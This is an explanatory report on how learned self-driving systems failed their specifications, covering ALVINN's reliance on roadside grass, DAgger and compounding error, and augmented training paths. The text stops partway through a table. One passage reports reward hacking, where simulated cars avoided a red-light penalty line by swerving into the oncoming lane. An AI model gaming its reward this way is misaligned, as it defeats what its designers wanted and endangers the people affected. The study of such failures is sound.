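# Learned driving systems since the 1980s: how they failed their specifications, and what general-purpose AI has taken from it

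## How a car learns to drive and what a specification failure is

A self-driving car has to turn what its cameras and other sensors record into steering, acceleration and braking, many times a second. Engineers have built the software for this in three main ways, which differ in how much of the driving follows rules written by people and how much a computer learns from examples. An engineer can reread a written rule after an accident, but nobody can read a trained network that way.

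### Rules, modules and single networks

The oldest way to make a car drive itself is to write the rules by hand, such as steering right when the left-hand line comes closer. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, a history of driving research at the chip maker NVIDIA, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) grant that such systems have one real advantage because engineers can explain their behaviour in plain language, but object that people cannot state the rules they use for seeing. For example, they expect that a rule-based system could manage the first stretch of a highway bridge near their New Jersey office but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repeated repairs have left the surface a patchwork. This prediction is their untested judgement, and they were building the alternative to rule-based systems.

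The alternative uses neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. In a modular system, engineers divide the work among a perception module that finds lanes, cars and pedestrians, a prediction module that estimates where the cars and pedestrians will go, and a planning module that picks a path. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that this design gives each part a clear objective and makes failures fairly easy to interpret. The problems arise in how the modules work together. A perception module can score well on detecting objects when that score has little to do with good planning, and it can discard information that the planner needed.

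An end-to-end system is a single trained network that turns sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. Early versions mapped camera pixels to a steering angle. Guan and colleagues note that the term now also covers networks with recognisable internal stages, such as a map of the surrounding scene, as long as engineers train all the stages together for the final driving task.

Commercial systems mix these approaches. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says it uses a few large models instead of many small ones, plus a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's reason for the extra layer is that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision.

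### Copying a driver and earning a reward

Behaviour cloning means training a network to predict what a human driver did from what the sensors recorded at that moment. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of ordinary driving and paired each camera image with the driver's steering at that instant. They wrote the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that driving straight ahead counts as zero. Training then adjusted the network to shrink the average of

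(network's 1/r − driver's 1/r)²

over all the images. Nobody told the network what a road was. The team discarded the frames in which the driver turned or changed lanes, since they wanted only lane following. They also added artificially shifted and rotated views, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back to its place within two seconds, because a network trained only on the human's own driving would slowly drift off the road. On a typical trip from their office the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

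Reinforcement learning needs no recordings of good driving. Engineers define a reward, a number the system receives as it acts, and training strengthens behaviour that increases it. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) contrasts this with imitation learning, where an expert's recorded actions define good behaviour instead of a reward.

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, tried this with a small electric car, one camera and 250 metres of road. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the total came to roughly the distance covered without help. Formally, training maximised the expected value of

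r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one time step and γ, here 0.9, discounts the future. Speed ten steps ahead thus counted for about a third as much as speed now. The car learned to follow its lane within a handful of attempts. Kendall and colleagues also noticed a weakness in their own reward: a car that earns by distance alone may avoid hard manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain.

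Gathering such experience on real roads is slow and carries some risk, so most reinforcement learning for driving happens in simulation. In GigaFlow, one well-known system, simulated cars learn by driving among one another. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in ten days.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers can measure how well a network drives with open-loop or closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the network's predicted actions with recorded ones, without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it sees next. Waymo likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes.

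The NVIDIA team of 2016 built an early closed-loop test out of recorded video. Their simulator shifted each new frame to match where the network's steering would have put the car, although the other traffic still did whatever it had done on the day. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The score was

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds ÷ total seconds) × 100

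so that ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. The six seconds and the one metre were the team's choices. A car that sat 90 centimetres off centre for the whole route would have scored 100%.

### What counts as a specification failure

That one-metre limit is part of the system's specification, which here means everything that defines good behaviour for the system: training examples, reward, test scores and written requirements. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly, for a document. A specification failure happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not want, even though it satisfies its specification or they trained it towards that specification.

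Many such failures begin with an unintended cue, or shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. The cue does no visible harm until there is a distribution shift, meaning that the situations the system meets in use differ from those in the training data. NVIDIA's engineers had this problem at a trade show in Las Vegas in 2017. They had tuned their car on recordings of the demonstration course made during a rainy spell. Its driving got worse when the sun came out, and when the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, the car no longer stayed in its lanes. Retraining on the new surroundings fixed both problems. Most likely, the network had been steering partly by the fencing, though Bojarski and colleagues do not claim in their 2020 history to have traced the cause.

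Causal confusion occurs when a cloned driver mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. For example, a brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human brakes, so a network that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is already on.

A reward can fail through reward hacking, which means earning a high reward or score in a way that defeats its purpose. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) penalised simulated cars for crossing a line on the road while the traffic light was red. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction, and some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around it.

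All of this happens outside driving too. Developers also use human examples and rewards to train general-purpose models, which are AI models built for many tasks, such as large language models.

### One junction, five explanations

Bad driving has other causes too, and a bystander may be unable to tell them apart. In an invented example, a car with a person in the driver's seat rolls through a stop sign at a quiet junction.

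| Explanation | What happened at the junction | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A cracked lens blurs the image, and the sign never appears in the data. | A working camera |
| Coding error | The network detects the sign in time, but a programmer has confused feet with metres in the braking code, and the car brakes too late. | A corrected line of code |
| Lack of capability | Training included thousands of half-hidden signs with the right response to each. The network still misses many, and its test scores show it. | A better network, or longer training towards the same goal |
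| Human supervisor's lapse | The makers require the driver to handle junctions, and the driver is reading a message. | An attentive driver, or a system that needs none |
| Specification failure | In the recordings, drivers at this kind of junction nearly always stopped behind another car. The network learned to brake for cars, scores well on tests drawn from the same recordings, and fails when the junction is empty. | Different examples, rewards or tests |

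These explanations can combine. A supervisor's lapse usually accompanies another failure, since the supervisor is there to catch the car's mistakes. It can also be hard to tell a capability failure from a specification failure. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a cloned driver, which fails behind a braking car, with one trained by self-play, in simulated traffic with other learning cars, which slows down and steers around it. The paper attributes the failure to training data with too few of the moments that precede a stop. On that account the fault is in the examples, and therefore in the specification, but many engineers would call it a lack of capability.

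Sisask and colleagues reported a real case similar to the junction example, in simulation. They trained a driving system on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Because yield signs are much more common there, they set no penalty for crossing either kind of line, wanting the car to stop only when it had to give way. They then tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator whose benchmarks count missed stops, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, no other relevant vehicle was present. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

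All 117 cases are failures by the benchmark's rules, but the 62% are roughly what the designers wanted. The dangerous 14% are harder to classify, because the reward did penalise collisions, so the problem may have been a poor policy rather than the reward. Classifying the cases depends on knowing what the designers wanted, which they had published.

Engineers with access to the system can often find the cause of a fault by changing one thing and driving again. When NVIDIA's team first put a steering network on a small wheeled robot, it followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that their training images covered recovery from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images, and the robot stayed on the path, which is good evidence that the original set of images had caused the drift.

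### From Navlab to driverless taxis

Learned and programmed driving developed side by side for decades, and most of the best-known long drives of the 1990s and 2000s used programmed systems. This report begins the history of learned driving with *ALVINN* (1988), in which Pomerleau trained a small network on simulated road images and then tested it on a real vehicle. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the driving competitions of 2004 to 2007.

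| Date | System | Programmed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Navlab 1, a van that Carnegie Mellon University filled with computers | Mostly programmed |
| 1988–89 | ALVINN, a neural network that steered Navlab 1 | Learned |
| 1994–95 | VaMP, a Mercedes from Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich, drives over 1,000 km in motorway traffic near Paris, then to Copenhagen and back | Mostly programmed |
| 2003–04 | DAVE, a half-metre model car, drives through junk-strewn yards and crashes about every 20 metres | Learned, by behaviour cloning |
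| 2004 | First DARPA Grand Challenge: the best entrants travel a few miles into the desert | Mostly programmed |
| 2005 | Stanford's Stanley wins the second Grand Challenge | Mostly programmed, with some learned parts |
| 2007 | Carnegie Mellon wins the DARPA Urban Challenge, among moving traffic | Mostly programmed |
| 2016 | NVIDIA's PilotNet steers on public roads in New Jersey | Learned, by behaviour cloning |
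| 2018 | Waymo opens a commercial robotaxi service in Phoenix | Mixed |
| 2023 | UniAD, a research system, trains perception, prediction and planning together | Learned, end to end |
| 2026 | Waymo passes 200 million driverless miles | Largely learned, with a separate checking layer |

The labels are approximate, especially for the competitions. Bojarski and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, machine learning played little or no role in the 2004 race, and that part of Stanford's software used it in 2005.

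Most recently, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

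### What outsiders cannot see

A car that drives into a work zone may have failed to detect the cones, detected them but planned badly, or relied on an outdated map. Only the company holds the logs needed to distinguish these causes, and companies rarely disclose which component failed. Limited disclosure also affects research. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them.

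Even full disclosure would not always show whether learning caused a failure. Bojarski and colleagues noted in 2016 that an end-to-end network has no clear boundary between the part that picks out road features and the part that steers, so a fault may have no single location. Because the training data and reward in published experiments are open to inspection, these experiments can support much firmer claims about learning than crashes and traffic violations on public roads. For some failures of commercial cars, the evidence does not show whether learning was involved at all.

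## ALVINN and the grass at the roadside

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is an unusually clear example of a network using an unintended cue, because its designer caught it doing so, found the cue in its weights and then trained it away. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's 1992 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes each step. The network was small enough that he could draw all its weights on a single page.

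### Four hidden units and four minutes of driving

ALVINN steered from one camera image at a time. The software shrank each image to 30 rows of 32 pixels and gave every pixel a single brightness value. For a colour camera the formula was

p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B)

where R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue. Pavement is strong in blue, while grass and yellow paint are weak in it, so roads came out bright and grass came out dark. The formula also removed most shadows. A last step rescaled the image so that its darkest 5% of pixels counted as −1 and its brightest 5% as +1.

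All 960 pixels fed into four hidden units, intermediate nodes that each added up the pixels using its own set of weights and squashed the total into the range from −1 to +1. The hidden units fed into 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 3,960 weights between units. Pomerleau also tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and with a second hidden layer, but they performed no better, and the extra units mostly duplicated one another.

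During training, the target was a hill of activity centred on the driver's steering direction:

xᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

where xᵢ is the target for output i and dᵢ is its distance, counted in units, from the correct direction. If the correct direction fell midway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80 and the next pair 0.54. Two nearly identical road images therefore had nearly identical targets. To drive, the software fitted a hill of the same shape to the network's outputs and steered towards its peak. On 66 test images, networks that had to switch on one unit and leave the rest off made steering errors 34% larger.

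The first versions of ALVINN learned from 1,200 simulated road images, and the network made mistakes when the real road curved more sharply than the simulated ones. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training on live images instead, while a person drove. In the version his thesis describes, the software took in a new image and the driver's steering direction every 2.5 seconds. It added 14 shifted and rotated copies with corrected steering, as NVIDIA's team later did. It put all 15 images into a store of 200 examples, adjusted the weights once on the whole store, and started again. About 100 rounds, or roughly four minutes, were enough.

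After a long right-hand bend, the store of training examples could fill up with right turns, and the network could learn to keep turning right. The software therefore chose which old examples to throw out so that the average steering direction in the store stayed close to straight ahead.

With this method, separate networks learned to follow a bicycle path, a dirt road, suburban streets and, with the camera turned slightly sideways, railway tracks. Nobody had to specify which parts of the image mattered. Pomerleau considered this the main advantage over hand-written road followers, but it also let a network learn to rely on the grass at the roadside.

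### A dark triangle in the corner

To train ALVINN for highway driving, a person drove the left lane of a divided road for about two miles. The grass median appeared in the small processed image as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew when the vehicle was too far left and needed to steer right, and shrank when it was too far right. Because only grass appeared at the left edge of the image throughout the drive, the triangle's size predicted the steering direction very well. The shifted copies probably strengthened this correlation, since each one changed the triangle's size and the correct steering together.

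Pomerleau then tested the network on 180 images from a highway drive, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left. He measured the steering error as the difference between the curve the network proposed and the curve the human was driving. The average error on the guardrail images was more than twice the average for the whole set. The guardrail appeared as a bright triangle in the corner where the network's earlier inputs had always had a dark one, though the lane markings were still there to steer by.

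He concluded that the network would have left the road and crashed if it had been in control on that stretch. The test was open-loop, so he was predicting the crash from recorded images. He did measure the doubling of the error, but on 32 images that came from one highway and must have looked much alike.

The test showed that guardrails disrupted the network but not why, so Pomerleau drew weight diagrams. Each hidden unit has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a picture of 30 by 32 squares, with white for pixels that excite the unit, black for pixels that inhibit it and grey for pixels that have little effect. In all four pictures, the upper corners were strongly black and white, while the centre and bottom, where the lane lay, were mostly grey. The right-hand corner mattered as well as the left because no car had overtaken during training, so that part of the scene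 had been just as steady.

Weight diagrams worked well here because the camera was fixed and the cue was always in the same corner. Pomerleau found them a rough tool in other cases. One diagram contained a column of large weights that he could not explain. Another looked normal even though the network's training road had no left turns. To find the fault in that network, he fed it images with the road at many positions and angles, and calculated how much each hidden unit added to the output for the correct steering direction. On left-hand bends, the units together suppressed the correct output. He called this method sensitivity analysis. It is also limited, because someone must first choose what to vary. Varying the road's position will reveal a lack of left turns in training, but would not by itself identify the grass as a cue.

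### Why more driving might not have helped

The obvious remedy is to train on a longer stretch of road, with some bridges and guardrails in it. Pomerleau doubted that this would work, and his reason applies to any network that learns by reducing its average error. Suppose that the grass is missing from a share p of the training images. Using it as a cue saves an average error g on the images that have grass and adds an average error l on those that do not. Training then favours the cue whenever

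(1 − p) × g > p × l

If one image in a hundred lacks grass, using the grass improves the network's training score unless it adds more than 99 times as much error on that image as it removes on an ordinary one. The network met its specification, which counted a steering error at a bridge like any other, but a driver would not accept leaving the road at a bridge once in a hundred miles.

Pomerleau considered making large errors count for more, or training only on images where the network and the human disagree, but rejected both methods. They would push the network hardest to copy the human driver's lapses of attention, and they wouldn't help with a bridge that never appeared in training. A third option, cutting the connections from the edges of the image, would require knowing beforehand which pixels would mislead the network, and that depends on the camera and the road.

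### Random noise hid the wrong thing

A common way to stop a network from relying on accidental features of its training set is to add random noise to the examples. Sietsma and Dow had reported that noise in training cut a network's error rate on new, clean examples from 17% to 0.5% in a task of sorting waves by frequency. Pomerleau tried the same with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount, usually small and occasionally large. He trained several networks on the same highway images with different amounts of noise.

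Every network trained with noise steered worse than the one trained without it, and they did particularly badly on the guardrail images. This was because the speckle hid the lane markings in the training images but left the big patch of grass plain to see.

Averaging over n pixels shrinks independent noise by a factor of √n. The average brightness of a 25-pixel lane marking therefore has a fifth of the noise of a single pixel, while that of a 225-pixel patch has a fifteenth. Random noise thus steers training towards large features, and on this highway the large feature, the grass, was unreliable. Noise had helped Sietsma and Dow because their task had no such feature.

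### Noise in the shape of a guardrail

What disturbs a driving network on a real road is a whole object that appears, disappears or changes colour. Pomerleau therefore wrote a program that made such changes to the training images. He called the result structured noise. The program worked as follows:

1. It altered three out of every four training images and left the fourth clean, so that the network did not forget how to handle ordinary scenes.
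2. In each image to be altered, it picked one starting pixel at random, with a preference for pixels near the two upper corners.
3. It checked whether that pixel belonged to a patch of similar brightness about the size of a real object. If so, it gave the whole patch a new random brightness. Dark grass might turn white, or blend into its surroundings and disappear.
4. If there was no such patch, it painted in a new one of uniform brightness.

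The shape of a new patch came from the network itself. The program chose one hidden unit, h, and let the patch grow outwards from the starting pixel s. It included another pixel i if

α × |wᵢₕ − wₛₕ| + (1 − α) × distance(i, s) < T

where wᵢₕ and wₛₕ are the weights from the two pixels to the hidden unit, T is a threshold and α is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3. The first term makes the patch follow areas to which the hidden unit gives similar weight, and the second keeps it compact. This had two advantages. The hidden units had already picked up the slant of objects along a road, which all seem to run towards the horizon, so the false objects slanted the same way. A patch that followed the weights also disturbed the hidden unit as much as a patch of its size could, because positive and negative weights did not cancel out. One of the patches Pomerleau shows looks very much like a car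 overtaking on the right.

The network trained this way did better on the full test set than either of the others, and its error on the guardrail images was not significantly different from its error on the full set. In its weight diagrams, the upper corners had faded to grey, and the hidden units now responded mainly to the line along the left edge of the lane. They gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which passing cars often covered.

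These results strongly suggest that the network's reliance on the grass caused the extra error. The error rose when the grass was gone, the large weights were where the grass had been, and both the large weights and the extra error disappeared when training made that corner unreliable.

The network trained without structured noise drove about four miles on a four-lane highway before a safety driver had to take over. The network trained with it drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, at an average of 45 miles per hour, and stopped only because the width of the road changed. Pomerleau describes this as a world record for autonomous driving at the time. It was the best of several runs, and two others came to a little over ten miles, so the fivefold gain should not be taken as exact. The network trained without noise had easier conditions, with little traffic and no guardrails, but it still swerved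 slightly towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were. Fourteen cars passed the other network during its long run without disturbing it. *Defense and Civilian Applications of the ALVINN Robot Driving System* (Pomerleau, 1994) later reported runs of more than 90 miles without human intervention.

### Two accounts of a bridge

The four-mile run ended at a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the grass beside the road. According to the thesis, the vehicle swerved sharply and the safety driver intervened. The network trained with structured noise later crossed the same bridge.

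Nature published a livelier, better-known version in October 2016, which Scientific American reprinted as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* In this version, Pomerleau is taking a Humvee through city streets in 1991 when it approaches a bridge and suddenly swerves. He grabs the wheel just in time to avoid a crash. Back in the laboratory, he tests the network's responses to different images at length and finds that it had been using the grassy roadside as its guide.

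The two accounts may well describe the same event. The highway vehicle was Navlab II, which *Second Annual Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1991) describes as a converted Humvee, and the unnamed safety driver could have been Pomerleau. But one account places the event on a highway and the other on city streets, and the interview took place 25 years after the event. The measured evidence for the grass cue comes from the guardrail images, the weight diagrams and the retrained network, and does not depend on either account. A swerve at a bridge alone could have had several causes, since a bridge also changes the road surface, the light and sometimes the width of the lane.

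### What structured noise left alone

Pomerleau knew that the edges of the scene are less reliable than the road ahead, but the training images did not show this. Structured noise worked because the program used this knowledge to generate training examples. He acknowledged that the noise model was crude. For instance, a car directly in front covers the middle of the image, where the program seldom added anything.

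Besides grass, he found another accidental cue, a small ditch along the right side of a dirt road. A network learned to drive this road in one direction without trouble. When the team turned the vehicle round, it stayed on the road but wandered from one edge to the other. The network's hidden units had learned to detect the ditch as well as the road, and the ditch was now on the left. A network trained on the bicycle path, however, could drive the path in both directions.

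A change in the weather could also make a network fail, even if it had not learned to rely on an accidental cue. Snow reverses the usual contrast, making the road darker than its surroundings. A network trained on bare ground could not drive in snow, and vice versa. Pomerleau could train a single network for both, but it took longer, and he preferred to switch between several specialised networks. To do that, he needed a way to tell when a network was in conditions it could not handle.

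### Asking the network to redraw the road

ALVINN always produced a steering direction, whether or not the road resembled anything in its training. Thorpe and Kanade note that a neural network usually gives no good indication that it is failing. Pomerleau first tried to detect failures from the shape of the output. On a familiar road, the values of the 30 outputs formed one clean peak, while at a fork they often formed two. But the output could also form a clean peak on an unfamiliar scene. On an artificial road image with a long gap in the right-hand line, the output was slightly closer to the ideal shape than on the normal image.

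Pomerleau's second method, described in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, added 960 more outputs to the network, one for each pixel, and trained them to reproduce the input image. The same four hidden units had to serve both steering and reconstruction. Four numbers cannot describe an arbitrary 960-pixel image, so the hidden units came to encode only what the training images had in common, such as the position and angle of the road. The network reproduced familiar scenes roughly as they were, but its reconstructions of unfamiliar scenes looked like the training images. In one demonstration, a network trained only on unbroken lane lines was given an image of a line with a gap, and its reconstruction filled the gap.

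To put a number on the match, he used the correlation between the input image I and the reconstruction R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) ÷ (σ_I × σ_R)

The first mean is the mean of the pixel-by-pixel products, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two images. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. It is 0 for a perfect match, 1 when the images are unrelated and 2 when one is the negative of the other. Unlike a pixel-by-pixel difference, which would have been simpler, this error does not grow when the reconstruction is only paler or darker than the original.

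Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single-lane path, passed an intersection and became a two-lane street. The network had trained for the single lane. At each point he compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, measured against a human driver. The two rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. (This figure compares two curves along the road, whereas ρ compares two images.)

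That is a close fit, but neighbouring images on a road are nearly the same, so the test amounts to about three kinds of scene. The older check on the shape of the output did almost as well; Pomerleau reports a correlation of 0.90 for the same network. The main advantage of reconstruction is that subtracting one image from the other shows which part of the scene is unfamiliar.

The team used the estimate in three ways. The vehicle slowed down when the reconstruction was poor. A sudden rise in the error near a mapped intersection confirmed that the vehicle had reached it. The system also ran several networks at once and steered by the one with the best reconstruction, which let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

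Pomerleau named several limits. Reproducing the whole image forces the hidden units to store details irrelevant to steering, which could make the steering worse, although he had not seen this happen. Giving each task its own hidden units would prevent this, but then the reconstruction might no longer predict the steering errors. The method also depends on a small network with narrow training, because a large one might reproduce almost anything. He had tested it only on driving. The thesis adds that the estimate will raise a false alarm when the unfamiliar part of a scene doesn't matter for steering.

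The reconstruction error also cannot show that the network is steering by the grass while the grass is still there. In the miles before the guardrail, the scene was familiar, so the reconstruction would have been good, and the steering was accurate. The method can warn only once the cue has gone missing. A guardrail in place of the median would probably have raised the reconstruction error, though the published tests used an intersection and a two-lane street instead.

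## Why small copying errors grow

ALVINN's grass cue failed when the roadside changed. A cloned driver can also drive off a road that has not changed, because its own steering takes the car to positions that the training data never covered. Researchers call this compounding error, a distribution shift that the system itself causes.

### How a cloned driver drifts

Take a network that has learned from a careful human who kept to the middle of the lane. It steers slightly too far left, and the car ends up 10 centimetres off centre. The human sometimes strayed that far, so the network has seen similar views and steers almost correctly. A second small error takes the car to 30 centimetres. The human hardly ever drove there, so training did little to correct the network's output for such a view, and the next error is likely to be larger. If it also points left, the car reaches a view even less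 like the training images, and so on to the kerb. (The distances are invented.)

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so many runs end well. But the network has not learned from the recordings how to steer back. Pomerleau noticed when he began training ALVINN on live images that a person who stays in the centre of the road never shows the network how to return to it. Recording more of the same driving adds few examples of recovery, and a better driver provides even fewer.

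The usual theory of learning from examples assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, whatever the network does. A driving network breaks this assumption because its actions affect its next inputs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can increase the network's errors.

### The T²ε bound

Their result is an upper limit on the cost of driving with the cloned policy:

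J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A policy is a rule that turns what the system observes into an action. The network's policy is π and the expert's is π*. A run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. J is the expected total cost of a run. The error rate ε is the chance that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert gets into.

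Suppose a run has T = 100 steps and the network's error rate on recordings of the expert is ε = 0.001. On those recordings, it makes an average of Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run, or one in every ten runs. When the network drives, the limit on the average number of extra steps off the road is T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10 per run. The average reaches 10 only if all the mistakes come at the first step and the car never recovers, so that one run in ten spends all 100 steps off the road. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run and the car never recovers, the average is about 5. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the limit.

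The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes very little about the task. It counts every disagreement with the expert, however slight, as a full mistake and allows for the worst possible consequences. Most steering errors on a real road are recoverable, so the bound does not predict how often a given car will crash. But Ross and Bagnell found a problem in which a cloned policy reaches the bound, so proving a tighter one requires more assumptions.

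### Letting the learner drive during training

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to collect the missing examples by letting the network make its mistakes during training. Their method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and the network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives, and the software records every situation it gets into.
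3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The software adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and retrains the network on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the engineers keep the network that does best on a validation test.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in step 2, fewer in each round, so that a poor early network does not fill the data with serious mistakes that later networks are unlikely to make. In the simplest version, which often worked best, the expert drives only in the first round.

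For DAgger the limit becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

where π̂ is the best policy from the N rounds. The new symbol u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. ε_N is the error rate of the single policy that would have done best, in hindsight, on the situations from all the rounds.

With T = 100, an error rate of 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 plus the constant, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course after a wrong action, u is 5 and the 0.1 becomes 0.5. If recovery is impossible, u is 100 and it becomes 10, the same as for plain cloning. DAgger therefore helps only where the expert can recover from mistakes.

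The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two error rates refer to different situations. A network that must handle the edge of the road as well as the centre may have a higher ε_N than ε. The proof also assumes unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex training loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The training loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex. With limited data, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or about 10,000 in the example with u = 1.

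In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues tested it in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel image, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell. With an earlier method of Ross and Bagnell's, which gradually mixed learned policies into the expert's, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Plain cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, since the laps were nearly all alike.

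In a second test, using Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no examples of getting unstuck.

Falling off the track in a game is harmless, but using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained network steer toward the kerb while a person records what they would have done. Engineers working with real cars have mostly looked for safer ways to get the same examples.

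### Shifted images, and a cue they created

Pomerleau had found one such way about twenty years earlier. He first considered having the driver swerve during training, but someone would have had to switch off the learning whenever the vehicle swerved away from the centre, and swerving in traffic is dangerous. He used the shifted images instead. In the first version, the software moved each image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right. Later it chose random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees.

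Each altered image also needed a new steering label. The software picked a point on the human's path, the distance the vehicle would cover in two to three seconds, and calculated the arc leading there:

r = (l² + d²) ÷ 2d

Here r is the radius of the arc, l is the distance ahead, and d is how far to the side of the point the vehicle would be if it drove straight. With l = 30 metres and d = 1 metre, the radius is about 450 metres, a gentle curve.

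Pomerleau shifted images to fill a gap in the training examples, but each shift left a strip at one side that the camera had never recorded. His first program filled each missing pixel from the nearest known point on the ground, which smeared the lane markings sideways. The length of the smear matched the size of the shift, and therefore the correct steering, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove badly by itself, when the images had no smears. He then filled the strip by extending features parallel to the road, and the average steering error on 100 test images fell by 37%.

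Pomerleau also tested the whole method by training three networks on a 150-metre stretch of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn, then having them drive a different 100 metres of the path at 4 miles per hour. The first network learned only from unaltered camera images, one at a time, and soon left the path on the right. The second trained with shifted and rotated images. It completed the stretch, but on average it drove 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third also trained on a store of past images, and its average offset was 2.7 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres.

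The last improvement came from storing earlier examples, since both networks had trained on shifted images. Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the right turn at the end of its training, which had biased it towards turning right. The test therefore shows that varied examples matter, but not whether they taught the network to recover from errors or only kept it from forgetting the rest of the path.

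### Three cameras instead of one

NVIDIA's 2016 system, DAVE-2, used the same idea with better equipment. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one, recorded the view from off centre. Bojarski and colleagues generated the other shifts, and all the rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera. The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorted cars, poles and trees. It chose the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread that the team had measured in human driving. The network used only the centre camera when it drove.

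The team reported 98% autonomy on local roads and ten miles without an intervention on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway. They did not compare the network with one trained without the side cameras, so these results don't show how much the off-centre views contributed. NVIDIA's best evidence is the small robot that stopped drifting once its training included rotated images.

### ChauffeurNet's perturbed paths

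Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, made that comparison at Waymo. Their network predicted the car's path over the next two seconds from a top-down drawing of the scene rather than from camera images. A separate perception system produced the drawing, which showed the road, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle. The network learned from about 30 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Plain cloning was still not good enough, because on narrow streets the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them, even where it could have steered around them.

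A drawing is much easier to alter convincingly than a photograph. The team took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and back to the original end. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to drive erratically. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other cars. Because the recordings contained no collisions for the network to learn from, the team kept these paths and added penalties for predicted positions that overlapped with another vehicle or left the road.

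They tested several versions in closed-loop simulation. All of them, including the plain one, hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples to stop the network from simply continuing it. In 20 scenarios, the car started off centre and at an angle as it approached a bend:

| Training | Recoveries out of 20 |
|---|---|
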